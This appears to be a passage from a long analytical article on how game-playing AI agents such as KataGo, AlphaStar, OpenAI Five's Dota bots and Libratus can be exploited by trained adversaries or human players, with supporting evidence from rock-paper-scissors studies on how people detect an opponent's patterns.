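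The computation needed to find new attacks limited the number of rounds. The adversaries' nine training runs took 5,114 processor-days in total, about 18 times as many as KataGo's defences. Since each defence took relatively little computation, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually produce a program with no weakness of this kind. They would first need a faster way to find varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which an agent fails, without training a new opponent each time. A similar search might supply more examples for Go, but the program might still fail against rings outside the collection.

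### A network without convolutions

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer to test whether convolutions cause the weakness. A vision transformer, a network originally designed for images, divides the board into small patches and can compare distant patches within a single layer, so information about one side of a ring can reach the other without passing through every stone in between.

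The new program learned only from self-play. If it had learned from KataGo's games instead, it might have copied KataGo's misjudgements, and the test would have been weak evidence about the type of network.

The transformer was slower and weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation, but *Vision transformer*, the attackers' page on the experiment, estimates that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. Its one loss, to Ryan Li, began with the flying dagger, the pattern that KataGo had learned from hand-written examples. Li agreed to avoid it in a rematch, and the program won.

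The original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. This result, like the adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, suggests that the programs share a weakness. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The successful attacks again used rings, often with several small groups inside them.

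The extra training took about 409 processor-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. Relative to the victim's training, attacking the transformer took more computation than attacking the May 2024 KataGo, whose attacker used less than 1% of the victim's computation for its final stage. But the transformer had trained for far less time than KataGo, so the comparison doesn't show that its design makes it safer.

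The network's design may still affect how serious the weakness is. *ResTNet* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) found that standard vision transformers did no better at Go than AlphaZero's original convolutional networks, and introduced a network that mixes the two designs. The paper reports that the mixed network was stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of ring positions better, though it still misjudged some.

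### Which explanations survive

The transformer experiment shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, but Wu's idea of a faulty local rule could still be right. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board, but training doesn't force it to do so correctly. It may have learned a similar shortcut because large rings were just as rare in its games. Before the experiment, Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

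The first two repairs make it unlikely that KataGo misjudges rings simply because it trained on too few of them. It trained on many games decided by a ring, and it learned to defend the rings it had seen. But it may have seen too few kinds of ring. Both repairs also started with a network that had already learned to misjudge rings. A network trained on varied ring attacks from the beginning might learn a better rule, whereas an existing network may only add exceptions to its old one.

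The weakness remained after a change of network, so convolutions are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate because every program known to have the weakness learned mainly by playing itself. But this is an argument by elimination, and they acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally.

The nine rounds of training are also some evidence that self-play alone isn't to blame. In 18% of its games, KataGo faced an opponent that attacked its rings, yet it failed to generalise. But it faced only one adversary at a time, and each adversary started from the previous one. Its opponents were therefore much less varied than those in AlphaStar's league, where several kinds of exploiter trained at once.

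Nobody has yet reported a test of population training on Go at this scale. A convincing test would train one program by self-play and another against a varied population, using the same type of network and the same total computation. Researchers would then train fresh adversaries against both. If the population-trained program proved much harder to beat, that would strongly support the self-play explanation. If both lost to rings, the more likely cause would be how neural networks generalise.

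Such a test could take a lot of computation. Under Czempin and Gleave's method, a population of just two opponents triples the total training. For a program like the May 2024 KataGo, that would mean about 125,000 processor-days. Opponents that only look for weaknesses might need much less, since the adversaries in all nine rounds together took about an eighth as much computation as training that KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also suggest PSRO and the method behind DeepNash, which has already worked in Stratego, where the game tree is far larger than in Go.

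Another possible defence is to let the program keep learning while an attacker learns to beat it, instead of freezing it.

### KataGo since 2024

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. It was the strongest KataGo network of its size, but larger networks had already begun to appear that month. They did not test the larger networks because their attack software would have needed substantial changes.

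KataGo has become considerably stronger since then. By mid-2026, its training site listed more than 95 million training games, and its highest-rated network belonged to a large new series released in April 2026. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the site. Such games also would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

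In 2026, KataGo also began to adopt transformers. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for a KataGo release in May, describes support for training them as experimental, and the playing program could not yet use them. The next major version was out by 5 August, according to the software directory Le Bottin Linux. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says KataGo's strongest transformer gives much better analysis at almost the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often.

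None of these reports measures how the new networks handle an adversary. Given the earlier transformer's losses, the change of design may not have fixed the ring weakness. But that program was much weaker than the new networks and had no special training on rings, so its losses don't show how often the new networks would lose.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack on the 2026 networks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, from December 2025, still uses the original attack on KataGo as its Go example. The latest measured result for an official KataGo network is therefore from 2024, when the larger ring attack won 56% of games against the May network at 65,536 visits.

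## Matches against people in StarCraft II and Dota 2

People have beaten learning agents in StarCraft II and Dota 2 without learning how from a trained adversary. The clearest cases come from a one-on-one Dota bot that visitors to a tournament could challenge as often as they liked. AlphaStar's opponents rarely had the chance to practise against one agent, so its matches provide much less evidence about exploitability. OpenAI Five lost only 42 of more than 7,000 public games, though it played a restricted version of Dota 2.

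### Ten agents in ten games

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar won all five private games against Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO. A week later it won five more against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. All ten games took place on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, the only race this version of AlphaStar could use.

MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played Zerg. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), TLO prepared with about a hundred Protoss games and judged his Protoss play to be below professional standard. AlphaStar's wins over MaNa are therefore better evidence of its strength.

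Neither player met the same agent twice. DeepMind calculated an equilibrium mixture of the agents in its league and drew opponents from it without replacement. David Silver, one of AlphaStar's two leaders, called the chosen five the least exploitable set in the league. Each agent in such a set may still have a counter, as rush, greed and defence do in the three-plan game. But a bad habit that MaNa noticed in one game could help him in the next only if the new agent shared it.

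MaNa said afterwards that he had seen different strategies in almost every game. He also said the match had made him realise how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

AlphaStar may also have won through precise control of its units, regardless of how good its strategy was. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) compares how fast the players gave commands. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa 270. But MaNa was fastest early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle. Over the five games, Korzekwa found 14 five-second stretches in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute in combat. In 15 games between human professionals, he found no clear case of anyone fighting at that speed without inflating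 the count with unnecessary commands.

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. Korzekwa thought speed was probably the main reason, though he found the question harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics did. If he is right, the ten wins are weak evidence that the agents' plans could not be countered, because superior control can make up for a poor plan.

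### MaNa's win

DeepMind announced the ten wins in a broadcast on 24 January 2019 that ended with a live game between MaNa and a new agent. The new agent had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas the December agents could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once.

Reports by Synced and The Escapist, together with players' comments in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), give the outline of the game:

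1. AlphaStar took an early lead by controlling its units quickly and accurately. It built a large army, mostly of one type of unit, and tended to move it around as a single group.
2. As this army advanced on MaNa's base, MaNa flew a few units into AlphaStar's. They were Immortals, which are heavily armoured ground units, in a flying transport called a Warp Prism.
3. AlphaStar pulled its army back to deal with the raid instead of splitting it.
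4. MaNa kept up the harassment, and AlphaStar kept responding in the same way. One of the commentators, known as Artosis, remarked during the game that MaNa could gain an advantage if he went on luring the army back.
5. The interruptions slowed the growth of AlphaStar's economy, while MaNa built an army of his own. He then attacked and won.

The raids may have mattered less to MaNa's win than they seemed to. According to a poster in the forum thread, MaNa said in a video that the Immortal drop had not won him the game.

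Korzekwa considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or AlphaStar's agents may have had easily exploitable flaws that MaNa did not find until his sixth game.

The camera could explain why the agent handled the raids so badly, because an agent that can see only one screen at a time has to remember what is happening elsewhere. Korzekwa noticed that this agent was worse than the December agents at dealing with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to divide its forces.

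Lack of training is also a plausible explanation. The agent had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and about half as long as those that beat MaNa. When those two groups played each other in the league, the agents that had trained longer won 94% of the time.

Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training were the main causes. By DeepMind's internal ratings, however, neither weakened the agent much. The camera agent reached more than 7,000 points, almost level with an agent that had trained for the same time without a camera, and at least as high as the agents that had beaten MaNa in December.

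But the internal rating came from games against other agents. If none of them raided a base and withdrew as MaNa did, an agent could get the highest rating without learning to respond. The high rating therefore fits well with the idea that the flaw was there all along, although it doesn't prove that the December agents had it. Korzekwa points out that nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether any agent had faced this kind of harassment in training.

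By January, MaNa had also played five games against AlphaStar and had five weeks to think about them, so he may have found a weakness he would have missed in December.

One game isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Repeating the raids against the December agents would have directly tested whether they shared the flaw. It is reasonably clear that this agent kept responding poorly to the raids and that a professional recognised this during the game. They played only once, so it is unknown whether he could have used the flaw to win again.

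### Grandmaster rank under anonymous play

In July 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play on StarCraft II's European ladder, the online system that matches players of similar rating. The new agents used the in-game camera, could play all three races, and were limited to 22 separate actions in any five seconds. They played from anonymous accounts, and only against people who had agreed to take part.

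DeepMind tested each race at three stages of training:

| Version | Training | Games planned per race | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | 84% |
| Midpoint | 27 days in the league | 60 | About 99.5% |
| Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | 99.8% |

The final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, compared with an average of 3,699 for the supervised version.

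Each race now had a single main agent, so a person who played it repeatedly could have studied its habits. DeepMind used the anonymous accounts to prevent this. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that DeepMind wanted to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions, and acknowledges that the test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. The Grandmaster rating measures how AlphaStar did against strong players who mostly didn't know they were playing it.

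Players identified the agent after 50 games, so DeepMind stopped the midpoint test early, while the agent's rating was still rising. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, partly to keep players from recognising the agent again.

Korzekwa describes how players recognised AlphaStar from recordings of their games. The suspected accounts never used control groups, which are keyboard shortcuts for selecting a set of units, and Korzekwa knew of no high-level human player who played without them. The Dutch streamer Lowko became suspicious when an opponent started lifting its buildings off the ground in a game it had clearly lost.

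Ignoring keyboard shortcuts doesn't hurt an agent that sends commands directly to the game, but some of the suspected agents' other reported habits did hurt their play. They trapped themselves in their own base with buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks, and persisted with tactics that weren't working. Korzekwa compares these mistakes to the flaw that MaNa exploited. If the accounts really were AlphaStar's, practice with the camera had not removed this kind of mistake.

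Even so, the suspected accounts won about 90–95% of their early games. An agent with a weakness can still lose few games when each opponent plays it only once, because most of them won't find the weakness in time. Huang and colleagues later remarked that people easily beat AlphaStar with some uncommon strategies, which suggests that it might have won less often if people had knowingly played it many times.

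### The one-on-one Dota bot

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the one-against-one bot's results against professionals and former professionals in August 2017, around The International, the game's annual world championship:

| Date | Opponent | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | Won 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | Won 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | Won 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | Won 10–0 |
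| 10 August | Sumail | Won 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi | Won 2–0 |

OpenAI kept training and adjusting the bot between matches, so these opponents did not all face the same agent. Sumail, regarded as the best one-on-one player, called the 10 August version unbeatable. He then played the previous day's version and beat it 2–1. The older version was weaker, but Sumail had also just played six practice games against a very similar opponent.

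Pajkatt won his game with a magic wand, an item that stores charges and turns them into health. He bought it unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and healed himself. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI had chosen a few dozen sets of items for training, and Pajkatt's wasn't among them.

Adding Pajkatt's items to the list fixed the problem. By the time Sumail played, the bot had learned to cast some spells from outside the opponent's vision, which stops a wand from gaining charges, a rule the developers hadn't known about.

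Self-play could also correct a weakness once it appeared in training. On Wednesday of that week, OpenAI noticed that its newest bot lost a lot of health at the very start of each game. The bot turned out to be baiting copies of itself into attacking too eagerly. With more training, it learned not to take the bait.

### Three exploits in public games

During the championship, OpenAI let visitors try to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

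**Pulling the creeps.** Creeps are computer-controlled soldiers that march from each base towards the enemy at regular intervals. A player could walk behind the bot's front towers just as its creeps appeared, and the creeps would chase the player instead of marching to the front. By repeating this, the player could lead dozens of them around the map. Without its creeps, the bot eventually lost its tower and therefore the game.

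Buying two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, gave the player a large advantage in movement speed at the start. The player could chase down and kill the bot early, then use that lead to get the second kill needed to win.

A raze is a blast of damage that a player aims by standing at the right distance and facing the right way. Several strong players were skilled enough to land three to five razes in quick succession and kill the bot before either side had gained a level.

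Pulling the creeps and buying speed mostly required knowing what to do, so one player could teach them to another. The razes were closer to ordinary good play. A player called SirActionSlacks tried another odd plan, distracting the bot with couriers, the animals that carry items to the heroes, but it failed.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 1,000 games people won, so the exploits' success rates are unknown. But the exploits show that an agent can beat some of the world's best players in ordinary matches and still lose to a simple trick. The professionals played at most ten games each and mostly tried to win in the usual way, while the visitors could try anything, and many of them played at the same time.

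These exploits come more from gaps in training than from a narrow style. The bot fought well in situations like those in its own games, but in those games neither side would lead a crowd of enemy creeps around the map. OpenAI (2018) reports that one test player consistently beat the bot, then began to lose after the developers randomised more of its training games, for example by changing the units' health and speed. The change worked against a known method, but, as with KataGo, another method might still have succeeded.

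Dozens of professionals practised against the bot in the months after the championship. The first of them to beat it with normal play did so on 7 September 2017, according to the student presentation *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019).

### How OpenAI Five trained

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. OpenAI included the earlier versions to prevent what it called "strategy collapse", so that the agent could still beat styles it had stopped using. Unlike AlphaStar's league, this training had no exploiters.

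OpenAI also added some variety to the games by randomising the heroes and their items and by assigning each hero to certain lanes, the main paths between the two bases. Heroes lost reward if they left their assigned lanes before a randomly chosen time. This encouraged the team to try arrangements that self-play alone might have dropped.

The agent still developed a recognisable style. Berner and colleagues report that early versions preferred large group fights to gathering resources. They could win in under 20 minutes if they gained an early advantage, but when opponents avoided fighting, these versions fell behind, could not recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. With further training, the agent learned to avoid fights when it was behind and to collect resources instead. Its play became more like that of humans, although it still moved heroes around the map more often than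 people do and used up its resources more readily.

Some of the agent's style came from the rules OpenAI chose. In its early public matches, every hero had its own courier that couldn't be killed, whereas in normal Dota 2 the whole team shares one that can. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the extra couriers kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could attack constantly instead of going home to recover. This constant pressure was partly a sensible response to an unusual rule, though an observer might have taken it for a fixed preference of the agent. The rewards for kills and gold probably shaped its style too.

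### From early losses to beating OG

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won the first two games of a match against a team of strong players that included professionals and commentators. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes, and the audience deliberately gave it a bad combination. Before play began, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, and it lost. The loss is weak evidence of its normal weaknesses, because it usually chose its own heroes.

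The human team had also started to notice the agent's habits. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes how a player blocked the path of one of the agent's heroes with a wall of rock, and the hero stood there until it died. Several times, players escaped by turning invisible, and the agent did little to stop them. The team used these weaknesses to put up a better fight in the second game, but still lost.

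Later that month, at The International, OpenAI Five lost to the professional team paiN Gaming in 51 minutes and to a team of Chinese stars in 45. It had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. It had trained with a single shared courier for less than a week, but OpenAI didn't believe the switch to one courier had caused the defeats. These two losses to stronger teams don't show that people had found a particular counter to its play.

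By April 2019, the agent had used eight times as much training computation as the August version. OpenAI (2019) estimates that the new version beat the August one in 99.9% of games, but notes that the comparison used the current rules, which the older version hadn't learned. The new version had won three private series against professional teams, each 2–0, before it played the world champions, OG.

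WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose heroes and tactics suited to early ambushes and unpredictable play, two supposed weaknesses of OpenAI Five. The first game was close until OpenAI Five began to look for team fights, which it won repeatedly, often with heroes that barely survived. OpenAI Five won the series 2–0.

In an interview afterwards, quoted by the machine learning writer Irpan, OG's player N0tail was confident that the team would win at least one game out of five. He thought that over 50 games they would begin to win "very very reliably", and he believed the agent had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision (which parts of the map each team can see). Nobody tested his prediction, because OpenAI retired the agent from professional matches after the series.

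### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against its agent in an online event called OpenAI Five Arena, to find out whether people could exploit it or beat it reliably. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so every team faced the same agent. The Arena was therefore a much better test of repeated play than AlphaStar's anonymous games.

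The agent played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42 games to 29 teams. The first human win came after more than six hours, in game 459, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

People abandoned 3,140 games, some as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes, and OpenAI counted these as wins because its agent never left. Excluding them barely changes the agent's win rate, which becomes 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses). But more than two-fifths of the games ended before people could play out a full strategy.

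A few teams accounted for most of the human wins. One team won ten times, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three others won three games in a row. WIN.gg reports a longest winning streak of ten games, which suggests that the ten wins were consecutive. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so by then this team was probably a clear favourite.

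WIN.gg reported that teams repeated whatever had worked for them, as one would expect against an agent that never changes. Neither the news reports nor OpenAI's paper describes the method used by the team with ten wins. The team may have found a reliable counter or simply played very well. A counter is more likely because the agent had beaten four professional teams without losing a game, but this evidence is indirect.

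Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses, and that no one had found an exploit as easy as those that work against hand-programmed bots. The results support him, because if a simple trick like pulling the creeps had worked, it would have spread quickly and the agent would have lost far more often. A method that needed five skilled players to work together could have been used by only one or two teams.

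The restrictions also removed some possible counters. OpenAI Five and its opponents had to choose from the same 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which ruled out any strategy that depended on the other 100. The rules also banned several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. Irpan calculates that 17 heroes allow only about 9.8 million possible pairs of teams, few enough for a program to evaluate every one when choosing its own team.

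People had four days to find a weakness, and most teams were far below professional level. OpenAI Five still had much room for improvement. OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its code and about a fifth of the original computation, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. By the formula used for the Go adversaries, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96 in this restricted game. Rerun hadn't trained to beat OpenAI Five in particular and was probably just a stronger player, so its wins don't reveal a trick that people could have copied.

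## How people learn to predict and beat a fixed opponent

To beat a fixed opponent by studying it, a person has to notice a pattern in its play, work out a reply and carry it out. Psychologists study the first two steps separately from skill by using very simple games, mostly rock-paper-scissors. For strong programs, the best evidence comes from Go, where an expert learned to beat KataGo by copying how another program played.

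### How long a habit takes to show

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and an observer wants to tell this apart from choosing each move a third of the time. Over *n* rounds, an unbiased player's share of rocks averages 1/3 and varies by chance, with a standard error of √(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ *n*). A common rule of thumb treats a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors. The difference here is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the observer needs

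2 × √(2 / (9*n*)) ≤ 1/6, which gives *n* ≥ 32

In 32 rounds, the biased player chooses rock 16 times on average, and an unbiased player between 10 and 11 times. An observer who calls a player biased after seeing 16 or more rocks will be wrong about an unbiased player about 4% of the time, but will detect the biased player only 57% of the time. Detecting the bias 80% of the time takes about twice as many rounds.

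Smaller habits take much longer to detect. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, it takes 200 rounds for the excess to reach two standard errors. In the three-plan war game, if a player opens with greed 50% of the time instead of the safe 40%, reaching the same threshold takes 96 games. At ten minutes a game, as in StarCraft II, finding this weakness would take 16 hours of play, and it is worth only 0.2 points a game. A player who always makes the same move is far easier to catch, because an unbiased player would make the same move five rounds in a row only once in 81 tries.

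These figures apply only if the observer already knows which habit to look for. Someone who tests for 25 habits, with a 4% false-positive rate on each test, should expect about one false discovery even if the opponent has no habits.

### Which patterns people find

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) tested how complicated a pattern can be before people miss it. In their first experiment, 218 students each played 300 rounds against one of seven simple bots. Each bot followed a fixed rule 90% of the time and otherwise played one of the other two moves. The students knew they would face the same opponent throughout, but not that it was a bot.

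*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) gives the students' average win rates. Random guessing would win a third of the rounds.

| What the bot's move depended on | Example of a rule | Students' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier move (four bots) | Play whatever beats its own last move | 57.9–66.5% |
| Its last move and the last result (two bots) | Repeat a move after a win, but change it after a loss or a tie | 39.7% and 41.3% |
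| Its last two moves and the last result (one bot) | A different rule for each of nine cases | 34.1% |

The students quickly found the rules that depended on one earlier move. Against the two bots that also used the last result, they improved only in the final 100 rounds, and even then they won reliably only after a tie, so they had apparently learned only part of the rule. They never did better than chance against the most complicated bot.

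A player who knew the rule could win 90% of rounds and lose 5% against any of the seven bots, an average gain of 0.85 points a round if a win scores 1 and a loss −1. The students' results varied because some rules were much harder to discover than others.

The students who failed had enough rounds to learn the rule. A student who thought of the right rule would have predicted nine moves out of ten, and five correct predictions in a row happen by luck only once in 243 tries. Even with the nine-case rule, a student would have seen each case about 33 times if the cases were equally common. But the students were playing for course credit and took about 12 minutes on average to finish all 300 rounds, so a professional with weeks to prepare might find more.

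### Thinking of the right rule

Cross and colleagues built a program around the language model GPT-4o to find out which step was holding people back. The program writes guesses about the opponent's rule in plain English, scores each guess by how well it predicts the next moves, and uses the best one to choose its own moves. It got results similar to the students' against six of the seven bots. The exception was a bot that copied its opponent's last move. The students exploited this bot easily, but the program usually misread it.

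When the researchers told the program the rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against every bot except the most complicated. It did almost as well when they gave it a list of all seven rules and let it work out which one applied. Letting it keep more of its own guesses, up to nine at a time, made little difference, and making the guesses more random lowered its performance.

The program did improve when the researchers told it to watch whether the bot's changes of move depended on the last result, without saying how. Its win rates against the two bots with such rules rose from near chance to 67% and 72%. This suggests that the hard part was thinking of the right kind of rule. But the program still struggled with the nine-case rule, which took 352 words to describe, even after reading the description.

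The evidence about people is indirect because only the program received the hints. A language model can also fail for reasons that don't apply to people, as the copying bot showed. Still, the result fits the students' play, since they did well whenever they were likely to think of the rule.

### Beliefs and temptations

People also consider how an opponent will react to them. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi compared several ways of learning in a repeated game with two actions per player. The simplest learner repeats actions that have brought high rewards. Another uses fictitious play, and a more sophisticated one also estimates how its own choices will change the opponent's. Among 64 people who played one another, this last model best described most players, while the simplest fitted fewer than 10%.

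In one of the game's two roles, an equilibrium player would choose the action with the highest possible payoff only a third of the time. People in that role chose it 48% of the time in their first 100 rounds, and only 15% of them earned more than their opponents. A person can therefore understand an opponent fairly well and still lose by choosing the action with the highest possible payoff too often.

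In another experiment, 76 people played 100 rounds against each of two learning programs. People in the favourable role earned more against the fictitious-play program than against the more sophisticated one. In the other role, the choice of program made no difference to earnings. Both programs adapted to the person, so they were harder to exploit than a fixed agent.

### What programs achieve at the same task

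Programs can beat a predictable rock-paper-scissors player by a much larger margin. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors…* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues assembled 43 bots from programming competitions held in the early 2000s, including some that were deliberately weak. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and the score was wins minus losses.

| Player | Average score against the 43 bots | Average loss to its worst opponent among them |
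|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (competition winner) | 288 | 4 |
| Best reinforcement-learning agent | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder (competition winner) | 255 | 5 |
| Language model (Chinchilla) | 201 | 46 |
| Random choice | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

(Nobody can really gain anything against random choice. The 9 is the largest of many averages that each contain some luck.)

Iocaine Powder runs many predictors at once. Some count how often the opponent has played each move, while others search the match for earlier sequences that resemble the latest one. For each prediction, the bot prepares a reply, and another in case the opponent expects the first. It then uses whichever strategy would have done best so far. The students had to think of a possible rule during the game, but Iocaine Powder's programmer had listed the possibilities in advance, so the bot could check all of them every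 round.

Experience with some opponents also helps against others. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 bots, then tested it on games between the remaining 13. It predicted 55.7% of their moves correctly, whereas random guessing would get a third right. People who have played many opponents may gain a similar advantage, though the researchers didn't test this.

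The researchers also trained several learning programs against each frozen bot. The best learner won an average of 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the best existing bot. The learning programs needed millions of matches to find these stronger counter-strategies, far more than any person could play.

Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method used to train DeepNash, plays safe and scored much less, averaging between −10 and 5 points a match. Like random choice, it gained few points from the weak bots.

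### Copying the Go attack by hand

A program trained to beat KataGo found its ring weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, then learned the attack from records of the program's games.

Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine followed the adversary's steps without computer help, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
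|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot | Normal games on the public server KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot given 3, 5 or 9 extra stones at the start | Won in all cases |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. With only fifteen games played, Pelrine's true win rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. However, *Human games*, a page on the attackers' website, explains that Pelrine captured the ring even in the one loss, which the bot won because it had enough points elsewhere.

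Nine extra stones are such a large advantage that, according to Wang and colleagues, a professional who started with them would almost never lose to anyone, human or computer. Against JBXKata005, Pelrine's encirclement still had several holes at move 141, and the bot could easily have saved its stones. It didn't, and it resigned at move 227. A person can therefore win without copying the adversary's moves exactly.

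At move 95 of the game against Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, Pelrine tried to complete the encirclement instead of connecting safely. Leela Zero could have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups. The choice would have been risky against a player who understood the position, but it made sense here because Leela Zero was likely to overlook the danger.

Pelrine also did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary did, which won only 6% of its games against that program. The comparison is rough because Pelrine played few games and Leela Zero's settings differed. But the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played Leela Zero, whereas Pelrine understood the aim of the attack and could adjust to a different opponent. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai with ring attacks.

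Pelrine already had the idea that people had missed from the records, so he did not need access to the programs' networks or a long series of practice games against each one. Similarly, the program in the rock-paper-scissors experiments did well once it had the right rule to test. A strong Go player has good reason not to think of the ring attack, since it begins with poor moves and a group that ought to die.

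### Attacks on the repaired programs

KataGo's later training made the attack harder to copy. Tseng and colleagues report that Pelrine studied the records of the newer adversaries and tried to reproduce four of their attacks, again without computer help during the games.

| Attack | Program | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all unsuccessful |
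| Second retrained ring attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Larger ring attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring attack | Vision transformer | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of the four attacks to carry out |

The gift attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose to sacrifice its two stones, but not enough to find what happens next. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. Otherwise, its search predicts that the opponent will accept the gift, and it is more likely to find the danger. The adversary could make the attack work at 512 visits but Pelrine could not, probably because the adversary can query KataGo's network before every move.

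Ring attacks leave the attacker more room for error, because the capture can come long after the decisive mistake. An attacker can counter deeper search by setting up a capture that is more moves away. For the larger ring, Pelrine mainly had to make the inside group big while keeping KataGo from invading it or connecting the ring to KataGo's other stones.

The second retrained attack has several parts that must fit together. In Pelrine's successful attempt, the final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger. Even with 4,096 visits, KataGo chose the wrong reply in that position. The adversary doesn't seem to use this kind of double threat, so it may be Pelrine's own addition to the attack.

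These results show that a determined expert can eventually win, but there are too few wins to estimate a success rate. Pelrine also did not test the May 2024 network by hand, although the adversary had learned the larger ring attack against it. Pelrine used the December network instead to make the attacks easier to compare.

### Poker professionals against Libratus

In January 2017, four leading professionals spent 20 days playing against Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and studying its play. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that they played 120,000 hands, an average of 1,500 a day each. Libratus finished ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, a margin that its developers consider too large to be luck.

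The professionals shared notes every day and looked for weaknesses in Libratus that they could all use. Halfway through the match, one of them, Jimmy Chou, said they had been hopeful for the first few days, but whenever they found a weakness, "the weakness disappears the next day". Slashdot's *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players* puts Libratus's lead at about that time at $693,531. The professionals lost over a million dollars more in the rest of the match, so their notes don't seem to have helped them catch up.

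*Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a program with three parts. The first solves a simplified version of the game in advance to get an overall strategy, the second works out the details as a hand develops, and the third improves the overall strategy over time. According to *CMU Group Describes "Superhuman" Poker AI in Science* (2017), published by PSC, the computing centre that ran Libratus, the program fixed potential weaknesses during the match based on how its opponents played.

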